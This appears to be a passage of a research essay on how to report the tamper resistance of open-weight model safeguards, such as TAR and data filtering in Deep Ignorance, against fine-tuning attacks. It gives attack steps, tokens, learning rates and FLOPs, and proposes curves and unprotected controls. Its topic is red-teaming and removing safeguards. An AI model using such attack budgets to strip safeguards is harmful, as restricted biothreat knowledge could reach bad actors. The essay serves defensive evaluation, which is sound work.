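- The safety threshold, and the capability that the model must keep. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss on MMLU-Pro instead of 10%, the attacks got more harmful answers, especially from two of the small Qwen3 models. One general test may be enough here, since most attacks that cost a model 10% on MMLU-Pro cost it at least as much on four other capability tests. The choice of harm test matters more. Increases on StrongREJECT had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests.
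- The data, and the share of it on the restricted subject. Good data may cost far more than the computing. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the makers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions.
- The number of steps, effective batch size, sequence length, optimiser, learning rates and schedules. Readers need the first three to convert between units, and the rest to see which attacks the claim covers.
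- The number of tokens processed and of unique tokens. The tester can count them exactly, while a reader has to guess at padding and at how the software split long texts.
- The FLOPs and the share of original compute. Some defences work by making each step of fine-tuning less effective. An earlier paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), establishes that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of them at the price of a linear increase in model size. Such an attack may take no more steps than one on an undefended model, but each step costs more, and a step count would miss the difference.
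- The type of chip, the GPU-hours for each run, and a rental price with its date. Otherwise nobody can update the dollar figure when prices change.
- The number of seeds and trials, and the rule for choosing the reported result. The worst of 40 trials and the average of four are different quantities.
- The number of people and their working hours, and whether this was their first attack of the kind. In small attacks this work can cost more than the chips.
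- Whether the figure is a lower bound or a break point, and for which attacks.

### A curve instead of an endpoint

A result at a single budget doesn't show how close the safeguard was to failing. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack on TAR five times, with the data in a different order each time. The model's loss on the restricted text stayed high in every run for the first 500 steps, then varied from run to run. The paper's headline budget of 500 steps is therefore close to the most that TAR can reliably withstand, but the average accuracy at 500 steps doesn't show this.

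The position of that edge also depends on the defence. Shortening TAR's simulated attacks from 64 steps to 32, 16 or 8 made the loss begin to fall earlier. Only a curve shows this, and someone deciding how much to spend on a defence can use it.

A curve also makes the choice of threshold less important, because readers can apply their own. Suppose models A and B both score 34% on WMDP after 300 million tokens. Model A has stayed at 34% since the first million tokens, while model B has risen steadily from 26%. Both pass with a threshold of 35%, but if model B keeps rising at the same rate, it will cross the threshold after another 37.5 million tokens, an eighth of the tester's budget.

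Tokens are a good horizontal axis for attacks on one model, and FLOPs are better when the models differ in size or some attacks use LoRA. Six widely spaced measurements, at 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 million tokens, would be enough to show both an early collapse and a slow decline. The plot should include the most harmful run as well as the average. The caption should mention whether the learning rate falls during the run.

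A summary such as the integral in TAMPERTEST can accompany the curve but can't replace it, since a sudden failure late in the run and a gradual one from the start can have the same integral.

### An unprotected control model

The second addition is to run the same attack on a control, which is the same model without the safeguard. The result can then be a ratio:

resistance ratio = break point of the protected model ÷ break point of the control

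Running the same attack on a control model without the safeguard shows whether the attack works. If a faulty training script or a badly chosen learning rate makes the attack ineffective, it will fail on the control too, and readers will know not to credit the safeguard. If the protected model never breaks, the paper can give only a lower bound on the ratio of its breaking point to the control's. For example, if the control breaks at 200 steps and the protected model has not broken by 10,000, the ratio is more than 50.

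O'Brien and colleagues compared their method with other defences, so their improvement of "more than an order of magnitude" is not a ratio of this kind. Rosati and colleagues provide one for the same models. They attacked the more strongly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart with 293 steps of plain gradient descent, using three seeds. The unfiltered model first reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after a median of 125 steps and the filtered model after 150, a ratio of 1.2.

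Even this small ratio is imprecise. All the recovery times are multiples of 25, which suggests that the team checked accuracy every 25 steps. If so, the unfiltered model crossed 60% between steps 101 and 125 and the filtered one between steps 126 and 150, so the true ratio could be anything from about 1.0 to 1.5.

Rosati and colleagues also changed the filtered model's weights before the attack, which took little compute. The change left the model's answers the same but altered how it responded to training. The filtered model then reached 60% after a median of 125 steps, as fast as the control. A change of the same kind slowed the unfiltered model to 225 steps, more than the filtered model took without such a change.

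The experiment is too limited to support their conclusion that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of the form in which the developers stored the model. It ran for 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original attack, and the 60% threshold applied to questions the models had trained on, so they could reach it by memorising the answers. On questions held back from training, the unfiltered model ended at 60.0% and the filtered one at 45.3%. The change to the weights raised the filtered model to 54.0%, reducing the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. The filtered model's results varied by about 5 points between seeds, so three runs are too few to show whether the remaining gap is real.

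The experiment is still a serious problem for anyone who quotes the original claim without its conditions. A ratio applies only to a particular class of attacks, and a small addition to that class lowered this ratio from 1.2 to 1.0.

Controls are harder to use when the safeguard works by keeping knowledge out of the model. On the questions that models can't answer from the options alone, the unfiltered control model scored 43.2% before any attack. If the threshold is 40%, the control exceeds it at step zero, and the ratio is undefined. Rosati and colleagues avoided this by setting the threshold above both models' starting scores. But a test with a threshold that high measures how quickly a model learns new answers, which is not quite the same as how long a safeguard keeps knowledge out. Testers can instead report the gap between the two models' scores at each budget.

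The ratio should always appear with the underlying numbers, because a safeguard that multiplies the attacker's work by 50 is of little use if the control breaks in ten steps.

### The *Deep Ignorance* claim in full

The table below uses the list above to restate the "10,000 steps and 300M tokens" claim alongside the 500-step claim for TAR. If an entry is marked "not reported" but includes a number, that number is an estimate from other published figures.

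| Item | *Deep Ignorance* | TAR, biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Two published filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters | Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR, retrained version |
| Attacks | Fine-tuning only: two full-parameter runs and two with LoRA | Fine-tuning only: 24 full-parameter attacks and two with LoRA |
| Highest accuracy that counts as safe | Not reported | Not reported |
| Capability the attacked model must keep | Not reported | Not reported |
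| Data | 24,453 papers, all on the restricted subject | Restricted text in 22 attacks, other text in two, both in two |
| Steps | 10,000 | 500 |
| Batch size | 16 | 64 in 22 attacks, 32 in two, 128 in two |
| Maximum example length | 2,048 tokens | 256 tokens, stated for two datasets |
| Optimiser | Not reported | Four kinds |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Schedule | Not reported | Three kinds |
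| Tokens processed | 305 million | Not reported; probably at most 16.4 million |
| FLOPs | Not reported; about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ for a full-parameter run | Not reported; probably at most 7.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Share of original compute | Not reported; about 0.055% | Not reported; about 0.0001% |
| Hardware and time | Two H200s for about 17 hours, unclear whether for one run or four | Not reported |
| Price | Not reported | Not reported |
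| Seeds | Not reported | Three for each attack |
| Trials before the reported attacks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reported result | Mean and standard deviation of the four runs | Mean for each attack and for all 26 |
| Working time | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kind of figure | Lower bound for these runs | Mixed, since some attacks partly succeeded |

In prose, the claim for *Deep Ignorance* would read as follows. Four fine-tuning runs of 10,000 steps used batches of 16, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 305 million tokens from papers on the restricted subject. After these runs, two filtered models had less biothreat knowledge on average than the unfiltered and circuit-broken models. The paper sets no threshold for success and does not report the optimiser, schedule, seeds or number of trials. The budget is a lower bound for these four runs, not for fine-tuning in general.

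This version is longer and weaker than the original, but another team could check it. Some of the gaps may be easy to fill, since O'Brien and colleagues have published code along with the models. They write that they tuned their attacks as well as they could, and they also tried mixing ordinary Wikipedia text into the data to find a stronger attack, which did not help. They don't report how many attempts they made.

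### Which conclusions about TAR survive

*Deep Ignorance* reports the longer of the two attacks by every measure of training volume. Its attack uses 20 times as many steps, at least 2.5 times as many examples and roughly 16 or more times as many FLOPs.

The table does not show that filtering is 20 times as durable as TAR, because nobody ran the same attack on both. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments, partly because it was resource-intensive and delicate to apply.

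The missing threshold could even reverse the order. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the two filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2% before any attack, while TAR averaged 35.2% after its attacks. With a limit of 38%, TAR would pass on average after 500 steps, and the filtered models would fail before any attack. That comparison would be unfair to filtering, because 405 of the 1,273 questions have options that give the answer away, and the filtered models did best on those. But a reader who compares only the step counts can't tell that the two papers measure safety on different sets of questions.

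The budgets also cover different ranges of attack settings. TAR's 500-step budget covers four optimisers, three schedules and a 20-fold range of learning rates, while the 10,000-step budget in *Deep Ignorance* covers a single learning rate.

TAR's advantage over the other defences in its own paper still holds, at least on average, because all of them faced the same attacks. Requiring the attacked model to stay useful might even strengthen TAR's result. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when an attack failed to restore the restricted knowledge, the model's general accuracy was also low afterwards. They regard this low accuracy as a problem for the attacker, but it is also a problem for an honest user whose fine-tuning data happens to include some restricted text.

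### What developers already report

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that the field did not yet have standard procedures for testing models under tampering. They had read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss described tampering tests, and none of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may have done work that they didn't describe.

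At least one more developer has since published an assessment that includes fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company decided to release the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and did a fine-tuning study to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

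That conclusion is a comparison, so it needs a different kind of control, which is the most capable open-weight model an attacker could already download, fine-tuned with the same budget and care. If the new model gets a week of tuning and the existing one an afternoon, the result partly measures the difference in effort.

Of these examples, TamperBench comes closest to a shared format. Its software requires users to declare every attack setting and can run the same attacks on any compatible model. For the five defended models in their main comparison, Hossain and colleagues tested the weights that each defence's developers had released, which avoids disputes about whether a re-implementation was faithful.

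### Is this too much to report?

Most of the items on the list take no extra work to report, because the training program can't start without them. Tamirisa and colleagues list the dataset, steps, optimiser, learning rate, schedule, batch size and type of fine-tuning for all 26 biology attacks in one table.

Testing five seeds on both the protected model and a control takes ten runs instead of one. For *Deep Ignorance*, at 34 GPU-hours and $156 a run, that would cost $1,560, compared with $476,000 for the pretraining. The proportion need not be higher for a large model. If each run takes 0.055% of the original compute, ten runs take about half a per cent. A search over dozens of settings would cost several times as much, and a developer who can't afford one should state how many settings it tried.

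Secrecy is a better reason for leaving out exact data and settings, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss study. A developer can still publish the threshold, the budget and the curve, and give the rest to an outside evaluator in confidence.

Working time is the item teams are least likely to have recorded. A rough entry such as "two researchers, three weeks, first attempt" is enough, since the purpose is to distinguish days from months. If a paper has room for only a few items, it should put the threshold, token count, range of learning rates and number of trials first, because readers can't reconstruct them from anything else.

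### Do policymakers need one number?

An eleven-part statement is too long for a regulator to put into a rule or for a minister to read. A single number can work if a standard fixes everything else, as one does for the 15-minute rating of safes. A standard for models could fix the attacks, the threshold, the required capability and the number of trials. The developer would then report one figure, such as "more than 300 million tokens", and the version of the standard. The words "more than" have to stay, because without them people will mistake a lower bound for the budget at which the safeguard fails.

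The right unit depends on the decision it will inform. For example, a rule about which attackers can afford an attack needs a budget in dollars. A regulator who asks how durable a model is without naming the decision will probably get an answer in whichever unit makes the number look largest.

A fixed set of attacks also gives developers a target to train against. Tamirisa and colleagues found that attacks combining restricted and ordinary text defeated early versions of TAR. They then added a 64-step version of this attack to the training, and accuracy on the restricted questions after full 500-step attacks of the same type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks fell less, from 44.9% to 35.2%. A score based only on the type of attack used in training would have made the improvement look about three times as large. Whoever maintains such a standard would need to keep some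 attacks unpublished and replace them regularly.
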